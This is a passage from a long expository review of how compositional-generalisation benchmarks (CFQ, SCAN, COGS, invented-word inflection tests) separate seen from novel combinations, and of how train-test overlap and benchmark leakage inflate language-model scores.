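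The real calculation uses compounds of many sizes and gives less weight to those that nearly always occur inside a larger one. An algorithm then builds the split one question at a time, choosing each one to keep both divergences close to their targets. Atom divergence may not exceed 0.02, but this limit still allows fairly large shifts in atom frequency. With only two atoms, a shift from 50:50 in training to 70:30 in the test gives a divergence of 0.021, just over the limit.

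Keysers and colleagues compared random splits with three splits of maximum compound divergence, training three architectures on about 96,000 CFQ questions or 8,000 SCAN commands:

| System | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
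| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Across splits with different levels of divergence, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11–22%. Some splits that look hard are mild by this measure. One CFQ split kept every query pattern in the test out of training, but its compound divergence was 0.008 because the new patterns consisted largely of smaller combinations that appeared in training.

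In the grid's terms, the parts of nearly every CFQ test item are seen, and the divergence measures how new their pairings are on average. Because it is calculated for the whole split, it can't be used to label individual questions as seen or novel, or to report accuracy separately for the two. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not follow any meaningful linguistic difference. COGS, by contrast, names each of its categories, so zero accuracy in one points to a specific failure.

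Two splits with the same divergence can also differ in difficulty. On the first of the three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ, the systems scored between 29% and 37%. Their averages over all three were below 20%, so the other two must have been much harder, although the three divergences were almost identical (0.69, 0.71 and 0.70). As with inflection, a single split is not enough. Some specialised methods now score close to 100% on CFQ as well, according to the survey in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*

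### Questions that a system has already answered

The tests so far were built to separate parts from combinations. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, instead sorted the questions in existing test sets. They examined three collections of factual questions, all randomly split into training and test sets, with no question appearing word for word in both.

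A program can check whether an answer occurs in training but can't reliably recognise a reworded question, so three annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each collection with training questions that had similar answers. In Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries, 32.5% of test questions had a paraphrase in training, and 63.6% had an answer that occurred there. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" paraphrases the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

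Lewis and colleagues reported accuracy for three groups. On Natural Questions the results were:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RAG (searches Wikipedia) | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| DPR (searches Wikipedia) | 41.3% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| T5-11B (no search) | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
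| Lookup of the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0% |
| BART (no search) | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |

The repeated questions match none of the four types and correspond to the items that the inflection procedure discards before sorting. With them left in, a lookup program that returns the stored answer to the closest training question matched BART, a trained neural network. Repeated questions account for about 22 of BART's 26.5 points and 23 of FiD's 51.4. T5-11B is the best of the six systems on repeated questions but scores 15 points below FiD overall.

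In the other two groups the question is new, and the answer is seen in one and novel in the other. A repeated question cannot have a novel answer, because Lewis and colleagues counted a question as repeated only if the answer was the same.

The drop from the third column to the last is partly due to harder questions. Countries, small numbers and famous people are common answers and tend to appear in training, so the "neither seen" group has more obscure answers. The T5 model had also trained on the development questions, which the overlap count left out. The official definition of "seen" in the 2022 inflection task had the same gap.

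A system might also have learned the facts behind a "new" question from other training questions about the same person or film. The checks on whole questions and whole answers would not detect this.

### Reporting by overlap in 2026

Papers still rarely report results by train-test overlap, but Kansal and Jha (2026) do so in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on medical questions generated from a knowledge graph, a network of simple facts such as "this drug may treat that disease". The 24,660 training questions each take a chain of one to three facts to answer, and the 3,675 test questions take two to five.

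The model chose the right one of four options for 83.6% of test questions, and for 89.3% of those that need five facts, a length it had not trained on. To check whether it had memorised pieces of the chains, Kansal and Jha found the longest run of consecutive facts that each test question shared with any training question. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared facts and 78.4% on those with a shared run of three. Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned to compose facts instead of memorising paths.

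The breakdown is evidence against memorised chains, although the three-fact group is only 1.0% of the test set, or about 37 questions, which gives a margin of error of 13 points either way. But the 82.0% weakens the claim about composition. To answer a question that shares no fact with the medical training set, the model must have already known the facts or found clues in the wording or the options. An 8-billion-parameter version of the same base model answered 65% of the questions correctly before any of this training. The overlap count covers only the medical training set, not the text used to build the base model.

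The count also doesn't identify the questions that matter most here, those that call for composition because all their facts occurred in training but in separate questions. A run of consecutive facts shows only whether part of the chain is familiar. The main text says that training and test are strictly separate even at the level of individual medical concepts, but the appendix explains that Kansal and Jha deliberately let single facts recur. If the appendix is right, a table by number of seen facts would be possible and more informative.

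### New combinations that do an old job

All of these tests treat a combination as new if it is absent from training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that this can be misleading, because two different combinations may do the same thing. They call this composition equivalence.

Their tests use chains of simple functions that a model applies to a string of letters. One function sorts the letters and another returns the most frequent letter. The order of these two makes no difference, because sorting a string does not change its most frequent letter and sorting a single letter leaves it unchanged. If "sort, then most frequent" is in training and "most frequent, then sort" is in the test, the test sequence is new but gives the same result as one seen in training. The counterpart in inflection is syncretism, where different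 feature combinations share the same word form.

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers to apply chains of functions drawn from two sets of six. The first set contains string operations such as sorting, extracting vowels and joining, and many different chains of these have the same effect. The second contains random substitution tables, which replace each letter with another fixed letter, and different chains of these almost never have the same effect. Some models wrote only the final answer (direct models), while others also wrote the result after each function (step-by-step models). None of the test chains appeared in training.

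With the substitution tables, direct models scored 0% on new chains of every length from two to six. When the researchers added a seventh function that returns its input unchanged and can go anywhere in a chain, the direct models became nearly perfect. A benchmark designer might add such a function just to make all chains equally long. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect with or without it, so the direct models' failure does not mean that the functions were too hard to learn.

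To vary the effect gradually, Pruthi and colleagues grouped the 720 orderings of the six string operations into classes with matching outputs. They then controlled how many test chains had a class-mate in training:

| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the definition of "equivalent". For this table, two chains counted as linked if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, accuracy on the supposedly unrelated chains was about 85%, because chains that agree on most inputs were now put in different classes and ended up on both sides of the train-test split.

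The low threshold also has a drawback, because the classes include chains linked only through intermediate ones, so two members of a class need not have similar outputs. The classes also differ in how their chains end. For instance, most chains in one class end with the same two functions, so withholding that class also withholds a familiar ending. Some of the drop at 0% could therefore come from the missing context. The substitution tables provide cleaner evidence, because Pruthi and colleagues could switch the equivalences in them on and off with one function.

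SCAN also has different commands with the same answer, such as "walk and walk" and "walk twice". Keysers and colleagues made a SCAN split in which none of the test set's command patterns occur in training, but 95% of its answer patterns do. A good score on that split would be weak evidence that a system can work out new behaviour.

A further experiment tested whether Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, could predict the output of real programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that contains several implementations of the same task. Fine-tuning on some implementations of a task substantially improved the model's predictions for the others, but predictions improved only slightly on tasks with no implementation in the fine-tuning data. The pattern held when random strings replaced the function names, so matching names does not explain it. Pruthi and colleagues do not call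 equivalence the only cause, because they could not control length, order or structure in real programs.

They argue that a test combination should count as new only if it computes something that no training combination does. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model can produce new behaviour, but it is too strict for other purposes. A model that recognises an unfamiliar program as another way to sort a list has generalised in a useful way, and the test should report this separately.

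### Familiar parts in unfamiliar places

Pruthi and colleagues also examined module coverage, meaning how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. The membership check would count a function as seen even if it occurred thousands of times in training but never came first in a chain.

They measure the shift for each position with

shift = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p),

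where *p* is a function's share of that position in training and *q* its share in the test, and then average over positions. If two functions each fill the first position half of the time in training, and one of them fills it 90% of the time in the test, the shift is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. If a function in the test never had that position in training, *p* is zero and the shift is infinite. A similar formula covers pairs of neighbouring functions.

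Accuracy fell steadily as the position shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. The effect also explains some odd failures. On the substitution tables with a do-nothing function, models that label each absolute position stopped improving once about half of the test chains had equivalents in training. Most of their errors were on chains that began with the do-nothing function. Models also needed four or five of a chain's seven equivalent versions in training before they got the others right.

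Step-by-step models often wrote the right final answer after wrong intermediate results on the string operations, but not on the substitution tables. Pruthi and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning. When several routes lead to the same answer, a model can find one that bypasses the functions it was supposed to apply. A test that scores only the final answer would count this as composition.

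### How much of a combination is new

When items have more than two parts, the same kind of test can vary widely in difficulty. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, pointed out that researchers had used one name for tests of very different difficulty. In their own tests, a model has to name every attribute of a pictured object correctly, such as its shape, size and colour. They proposed an index *c* to tell such tests apart. Every test picture shares at least *c* attributes with some training picture.

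With three attributes, the possibilities are as follows:

| *c* | What training leaves out | Nearest training pictures for a small blue cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | small blue cubes | small red cube, large blue cube, small blue ball |
| 1 | every small cube, every blue cube and every small blue object | small red ball, large red cube, large blue ball |
| 0 | every small object, every blue object and every cube | large red ball |

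When *c* equals the number of attributes, 3 in this example, nothing is withheld and the test is ordinary. When *c* is 0, the test has new values, like an ablative that never occurs in training. When *c* is 1 or 2, every attribute value is familiar and only the combinations are new. The four-way grid would put the *c* = 1 and *c* = 2 versions of the small blue cube in the same cell.

The researchers trained more than 5,000 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on six sets of pictures. They kept the number of training pictures and the variety of combinations fixed, so that only the similarity between training and test changed. No model generalised at *c* = 0, almost all were perfect when nothing was withheld, and accuracy mostly rose with *c* in between. On two of the sets, most models scored close to 100% as long as test pictures shared at least two attributes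 with training pictures, but struggled at *c* = 1. A model can pass the easier test by treating "small cube" as one unit, but at *c* = 1 the training pictures leave out that pair.

Architecture also made a difference. Networks with a separate small encoder for each attribute beat an ordinary network of the same kind by 23 percentage points on average, with at most 16% more parameters. The method needs data with every relevant attribute labelled, and Camposampiero and colleagues leave noisy photographs with unknown attributes to later work.

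The index may help explain some of the inflection results. In a paradigm as large as the Turkish verb's, a randomly withheld feature set usually has neighbours in training that differ in just one feature. The Swahili probes were stricter because they removed the "we" prefix from nearly every tense, which is closer to *c* = 1. Researchers could compute an equivalent of *c* for each test item by counting the features it shares with the nearest training feature set, but none of the inflection studies described above did so.

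### Choosing the parts

The same test item can change type when the list of parts changes, even though the training data stay the same:

| Test item | With whole patterns as parts | With smaller parts |
|---|---|---|
| *guakamole*, N;DAT;PL | feature set novel | dative and plural both seen |
| "The cake on the table burned" | sentence structure novel | modified noun phrase and subject position both seen |
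| a small blue cube, *c* = 1 | combination novel | small, blue and cube all seen |
| "most frequent, then sort" | chain novel | both functions seen, and so is their joint effect |

The test is fair if the smaller parts are the right ones, since a learner has then met everything it needs. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* attributes the zero score on modified subjects to direction, because modified noun phrases in training appear only to the right of the verb. If English grammar has one rule that lets any noun phrase take a modifier, the test is a new combination of known parts. But if a learner's rules specify a direction, the leftward rule is a new part, and the training data give no evidence for it.

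*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) measures this by counting, without a trained model. For each of the 21 COGS categories, it checks which test sentences the training set already covers, first with strict matching and then with progressively looser definitions of the same structure. Different categories become covered under different definitions, such as one that treats sentences as alike if their words have the same roles. Some test sentences remain uncovered under every definition tried, mostly because their structures have no match in training. Running such a count before training any system would show which items a learner is expected to solve, and by what generalisation.

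A list of parts should also give the number of training contexts in which each part occurs. In SCAN, "jump" counted as seen whether it appeared in training only on its own or also in 32 longer commands.

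## Models whose training data cannot be inspected

Sorting test items by type requires lists of the lemmas and feature sets in the training data. For most large language models, nobody outside the company can compile these lists, because developers rarely publish the pretraining text. That text is also not organised as triples of lemma, features and inflected form. *Walked* appears in ordinary sentences without labels, so the training data may contain the word thousands of times without ever pairing it with (walk, V;PST).

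In one COGS test, *hedgehog* occurs in training only as a subject. This restriction holds for a small network trained only on COGS, but a model that has read a large part of the web has almost certainly seen *hedgehog* as an object, in sentences about people feeding, finding or photographing hedgehogs. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this combination leakage, meaning that a combination the test treats as unseen has occurred in pretraining. It can happen even if no copy of the benchmark reached the web.

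Replacing the words in a test with ones that pretraining cannot have covered gives a rough idea of how much overlap with the pretraining data affects the results. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that such a replacement drastically lowers the accuracy of pretrained models but not that of models without pretraining. Earlier exposure to the original words is the obvious explanation, though pretrained models may also handle unfamiliar words poorly in any position. However, *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) reports that its results held when pseudo-words replaced the meaningful words in an inference test (*dog* became *ozf*).

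### Asking for the rule instead of the answer

In April 2026 Xu and colleagues argued for giving up train-test splits in this setting. One of their reasons is combination leakage. The other is that an accuracy figure reveals little about the rule a model has found. Their alternative withholds nothing:

1. Invent a mapping from four letters to a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and controls four squares of the grid.
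2. Show the model all 16 inputs with their grids, and ask for a Python program that describes how the grids come about.
3. Reduce the program to a lookup table. Each row of the table costs one point for every letter it reads and one for every square it fills.
4. Run the program, and add 20 points for each wrong grid, which is the cost of listing that input and its grid in full.
5. Convert the total cost to a score between 0 and 100.

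A program that has found the rule needs eight rows, one for each value of each letter, and costs 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists the 16 examples costs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. The score is

score = 100 × (320 − cost) ÷ 280,

with anything below 0 set to 0. A program as short as the ideal one that gets two grids wrong costs 80 and scores 86.

Xu and colleagues varied which squares a letter controls. Each figure is an average over 30 random mappings:

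| Model | Row 1 for letter 1, and so on | Rows in shuffled order | 2 × 2 blocks | Columns | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 73.2 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 76.6 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 79.0 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is equally simple in every column of the table, so the drop from left to right shows how much these models depended on a layout that is easy to spot in a line of text. Weak programming ability doesn't explain the drop, because when Xu and colleagues described the random-squares rule in words, the four models they checked turned it into a correct program at least 98% of the time.

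The score has a serious problem as a measure of composition, though. Xu and colleagues also ran the conventional test, in which a model sees eight of the 16 examples and produces the grid for a new input. With 2 × 2 blocks, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 86.7% of the new grids right, but its rule score was 1.9. It could hardly have got so many 16-square grids right without combining the parts correctly. The low score probably reflects the kind of program it wrote, since a program that lists all the examples is correct but scores zero. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two measures and leave open which of them matters.

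The mappings on these grids are random and new, which prevents combination leakage with or without a split, so the conventional test avoids it too. If researchers applied the method to English verbs, the past-tense rule itself would have leaked, because a model could recite it from any grammar book in its pretraining text. The method also depends on hand-written heuristics for turning programs into tables, which Xu and colleagues regard as a lasting obstacle to using it on harder tasks.

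### Invented words

Testers who cannot inspect a model's training data can still get a novel lemma by inventing a word. Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, used invented roots in Turkish and Finnish. In their productivity task, the model has to build a word from a root and a shuffled list of affixes. In their systematicity task, it has to judge whether a finished word is well formed. The Turkish set has 1,049 words with one to seven affixes. Each real root is paired with an invented root that takes the same affixes, and the prompt gives the real root as the invented root's meaning.

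Of the four model families they tested, GPT-4 did best, and the others barely beat a program that joined the affixes in random order. GPT-4 still trailed native speakers by a wide margin:

| Task | Gap with real roots (points) | Gap with invented roots (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, building the word | 43 | 51 |
| Finnish, building the word | 40.8 | 48.9 |
| Turkish, judging every version of a word correctly | 19.1 | 46.5 |
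| Finnish, judging every version of a word correctly | 8.8 | 25.2 |

On word building, GPT-4 scored about ten points lower with invented roots than with real ones, compared with drops of 3 points for the Turkish speakers and 1.7 for the Finnish speakers. Longer words lowered its score far more, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest Turkish words with either kind of root. The prompt supplied the affixes in their finished spelling, so the model only had to put them in order, not choose endings or adjust vowels. Listing the affixes in the right order raised scores by up to 20 points. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and the speakers therefore reflects difficulty with ordering long chains of affixes, and only a small part reflects the invented roots.

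These are results for models from 2024, and the picture was already different in a March 2026 study of Arabic, even for GPT-4 itself. Arabic builds words by fitting a root of three consonants into a pattern. The root *k-t-b* and the pattern *mafʿūl*, for instance, give *maktūb* ("written"). Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, tested seven models on 130 real combinations and on 100 made from 20 invented roots. Six of them scored as follows:

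| Model | Real roots | Invented roots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Fanar (Arabic-centred) | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| ALLaM (Arabic-centred) | 66.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 | 26.2% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o loses no accuracy on novel roots, but ALLaM loses most of its accuracy. Alakeel and colleagues conclude that ALLaM relies on memorised words. In one error, it answered *nāfiʿ* ("useful") instead of the correct but meaningless *nifāgh*. The real items cover 13 patterns and the invented ones only five, so the two sets aren't fully comparable.

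The task GPT-4o succeeds at is also easier than it looks. Grammarians write Arabic patterns with the dummy root *f-ʿ-l*, so a model can solve the task by replacing those three letters, which is more or less what the prompt instructs. Alakeel and colleagues accept that instruction following may drive the scores.

### The pull of real words

ALLaM's *nāfiʿ* is a common type of error. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) called it real word bias in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, which tested GPT-3.5 on invented words in four languages. The model gave *fried* as the past tense of *fride* and *did* as that of *dedo*. In German it gave *Ozeane* ("oceans") as the plural of *Ozeak*. Each answer has the right tense or number but is a form of a different, real word. The bias was strongest in English and German, the two languages with the most training data. Weissweiler and colleagues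 suspect this is because an invented word in those languages has more real words close to it.

Exact-match scoring counts *fried* as a failure of inflection, although the model may have learned the rule and got only the stem wrong. The test words make stem errors more likely, because Weissweiler and colleagues created the English ones by changing one or two letters of real irregular verbs.

Closeness to a real word can also make a test too easy. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, changed the first consonant of real nouns to make words such as *bocket*, *capkin* and *rospital*. Six models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok 3, formed plurals in four languages about as accurately as people. But a model that knows *pockets* needs no general rule to produce *bockets*. In Greek, the plural depends on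 a noun's class, and the main clue to the class is the ending, which stays the same when the first consonant changes. People can use the same clue, so the comparison with human speakers is fair, but the items are weak evidence that a model has a rule that applies beyond the most similar word it knows.

### What the prompt gives away

A language model can also learn from its prompt, which often contains solved examples. In effect these are training triples, and a membership check should count them. The best English prompts in the study of GPT-3.5 were short, and the number of examples in them made a large difference in some languages:

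| Language | No example | One example | Several examples | Best system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.4% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| German | 88.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 94.3% |
| Turkish | 3.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Tamil | 0% | 3.3% | 43.4% | 63.3% |

(An answer counts as correct if it is among the five that human speakers gave most often, except in Turkish, which has one right answer.)

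One solved Turkish example raised accuracy by 55 points. The example may have clarified the question for the model or given it the ending. If it gave the ending, the result is weak evidence of what the model had learned in pretraining. A second example with a different ending would help to distinguish these explanations. Alakeel and colleagues' single example used the same pattern that the model then had to apply, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o did almost as well without the example.

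Tokenisation causes a subtler problem. Language models read text in tokens, which are often several letters long, so an unfamiliar word reaches the model as a string of familiar tokens. If a model splits *bocket* into *b* and *ocket*, it may have learned what follows *ocket* from *rockets* and *pockets*. Several studies have checked whether splitting words hurts performance. Weissweiler and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of tokens. GPT-4 splits an Arabic word into four tokens on average and GPT-4o into fewer than two, yet both handle invented roots well. These checks don't rule out the possibility that familiar tokens help.

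*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) avoids the chunks by using reserved tokens, which are in some models' vocabularies but never occurred in training. A word made from such a token is truly novel. The researchers gave the token a vector close to those of real words and varied only the part that encodes whether a word begins with a vowel sound. Three models then translated a Chinese sentence about seeing one of the things the token named, and in all three, the choice between *a* and *an* followed the change. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and because the token has no letters, it is better suited to testing choices in neighbouring words than changes inside the word.

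### Rare real words

*MORFES*, released in July 2026, uses only real Greek words, preferably rare ones, on the assumption that a model is less likely to have memorised their forms. Its developers at Sophea AI used film subtitles to estimate how common each of the 500 lemmas is. They measured this on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. Of the lemmas, 224 have a value of 3 or less, 254 lie between 3 and 4, eight are above 4, and 14 have no value because the relevant forms don't occur in the subtitles.

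A value of 3 means one occurrence per million words. That is rare for a person, but a model trained on a billion words of Greek will have seen such a word about a thousand times. The model has therefore almost certainly seen both these lemmas and the feature sets. The items are "both seen" at best, and the answers themselves may have been in the training data. The developers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

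They could control part of the training data for one model, Sophea-Genesis-1, which they made by further training Qwen3.6-27B. They kept all 500 lemmas out of the part of that data that teaches inflection. Each test item has one version in which the model chooses between four forms and another in which it writes the form or a whole set of forms.

| Model | Chooses correctly | Writes everything correctly |
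|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama-Krikri-8B (Greek) | 81.6% | 30.2% |
| Meltemi-7B (Greek) | 76.8% | 13.6% |

For the inflection lessons alone, the test is a lemma split, and the 21-point gain over Qwen3.6-27B is good evidence that the lessons helped with other words. It is less clear how they helped. The lessons may have taught the model rules, or made it easier for the model to retrieve forms it had read in pretraining. They may also have taught it to write out a set of forms in the right format, which half of the items require. Sophea AI has not published the training data, and the exclusion doesn't cover the rest of the further training.

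The gap between the columns suggests that tests which only ask a model to choose a form can overstate its ability to produce one. Meltemi chose the right form for more than three quarters of the items but could write it for fewer than one in seven. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash sorted invented adjectives and verbs into the right classes in 19 or 20 cases out of 20. Those models are much newer than most of the ones above, but sorting a word is also easier than inflecting it.

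### Which types come back

Invented and rare words mostly vary the lemma, so to get a novel feature set, the tester has to invent the grammar. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes rules of fictional languages in plain English, without example outputs. The rules were chosen to conflict with common patterns in real text. Each of five model set-ups, including GPT-4o and a Llama model without instruction training, answered 50 times per rule. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This shows that models can follow such rules, but not how often they do. Because the rule is in the prompt, success also depends on how well a model follows instructions, whereas a learner in an inflection test has to work the rule out from examples.

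Sorted by what the model can have met before the test, the substitutes look like this:

| Test item | Lemma | Feature set | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word, common inflection | novel, though its chunks may be familiar | seen | only the feature set seen |
| Invented root, seven affixes | novel | unknown | only the feature set seen, or neither |
| Reserved token | novel | seen | only the feature set seen |
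| Rare real word | seen | seen | both seen, unless the answer was seen too |
| Real word, invented rule | seen | novel until the prompt explains it | only the lemma seen |
| Rule generation | – | – | none, since nothing is held out |

An invented word with an invented rule would fill the remaining type, "neither seen". The type "both seen" is the hardest to test with real words, because one can't show that the word and the feature combination never appeared together in the training data. Invented words avoid this problem if the prompt supplies some of their forms and asks for another, as the Spanish experiments did with two forms of each verb. The models in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* were trained from scratch, so the novelty was certain in their case.

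### Leaked items and leaked combinations

Researchers can measure one kind of leakage in a closed model, the presence of the test questions themselves in its training text. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues did so in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* for four base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test set. A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing.

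| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles), leaked | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
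| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| The same, with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first place to last on the adjusted score. This score may underrate a model, because the model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. It may also overrate a model, because the adjustment covers only the items that the model recites, and Qin and colleagues note that zero matches don't prove the training data clean.

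The WinoGrande row is a false positive. The benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the solver has to name who gets the easier cases, which is Maria. In its twin the cases are harder, and the answer is Sarah. A model that sees one twin can compose the other, so even an exact match is weak evidence of leakage when an item follows from parts already in the prompt. Inflected forms are an extreme case, because a model's writing *walked* after *walk* doesn't show where it got the word.

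Matching also misses leaked combinations. It can find a leaked test item because the item is a fixed string, long enough that hardly anyone would write it by accident. A combination can appear in many different sentences. For example, any sentence with a hedgehog as the object would give away the COGS item without looking like a COGS question. Even with the full training set, Lewis and colleagues needed human annotators to find reworded questions. In tests of composition equivalence, where two different chains of functions have the same effect, the leaked version may not even have its parts in the same order as the test item.

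Changing the test items is an indirect way to check for overlap. Qin and colleagues ran two agents on 89 programming tasks and on versions of them with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are consistent with the agents having memorised solutions, but the altered tasks may be harder, and the experiment included no model known not to have been trained on the originals.

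Searching for combinations directly requires access to the training corpus. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) uses a public pretraining corpus and sorts words by how often they occur in it. Its inflection test includes a group with a count of zero, because some automatically generated forms never occur in the corpus. If other forms of the word do occur, such an item is "both seen" and the answer is new.

When a model's training data cannot be inspected, a public dataset can stand in for it. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, uses this approach to study CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. The benchmarks test whether a model prefers the right caption, such as "a red car and a blue bus", to one with the attributes swapped, such as "a blue car and a red bus". Peng and colleagues checked which pairings of attribute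 and object occur in COCO, a public set of captioned photographs. On one benchmark, 79.8% of the right captions overlapped with COCO, compared with 41.8% of the swapped ones, so a model could often succeed by choosing the more familiar pairing. Only 1.2% of the items had no pairing from COCO.

When they kept only items whose pairings were either all present in COCO or all absent from it, the ranking of the models changed. On synthetic pictures, where they controlled the exposure, accuracy fell steadily from fully seen to fully unseen pairings in all nine versions of CLIP. A pairing found in COCO is probably common enough to have appeared in the model's training data, but one missing from COCO may still occur in that much larger set, so using COCO probably understates the gap between seen and unseen pairings.
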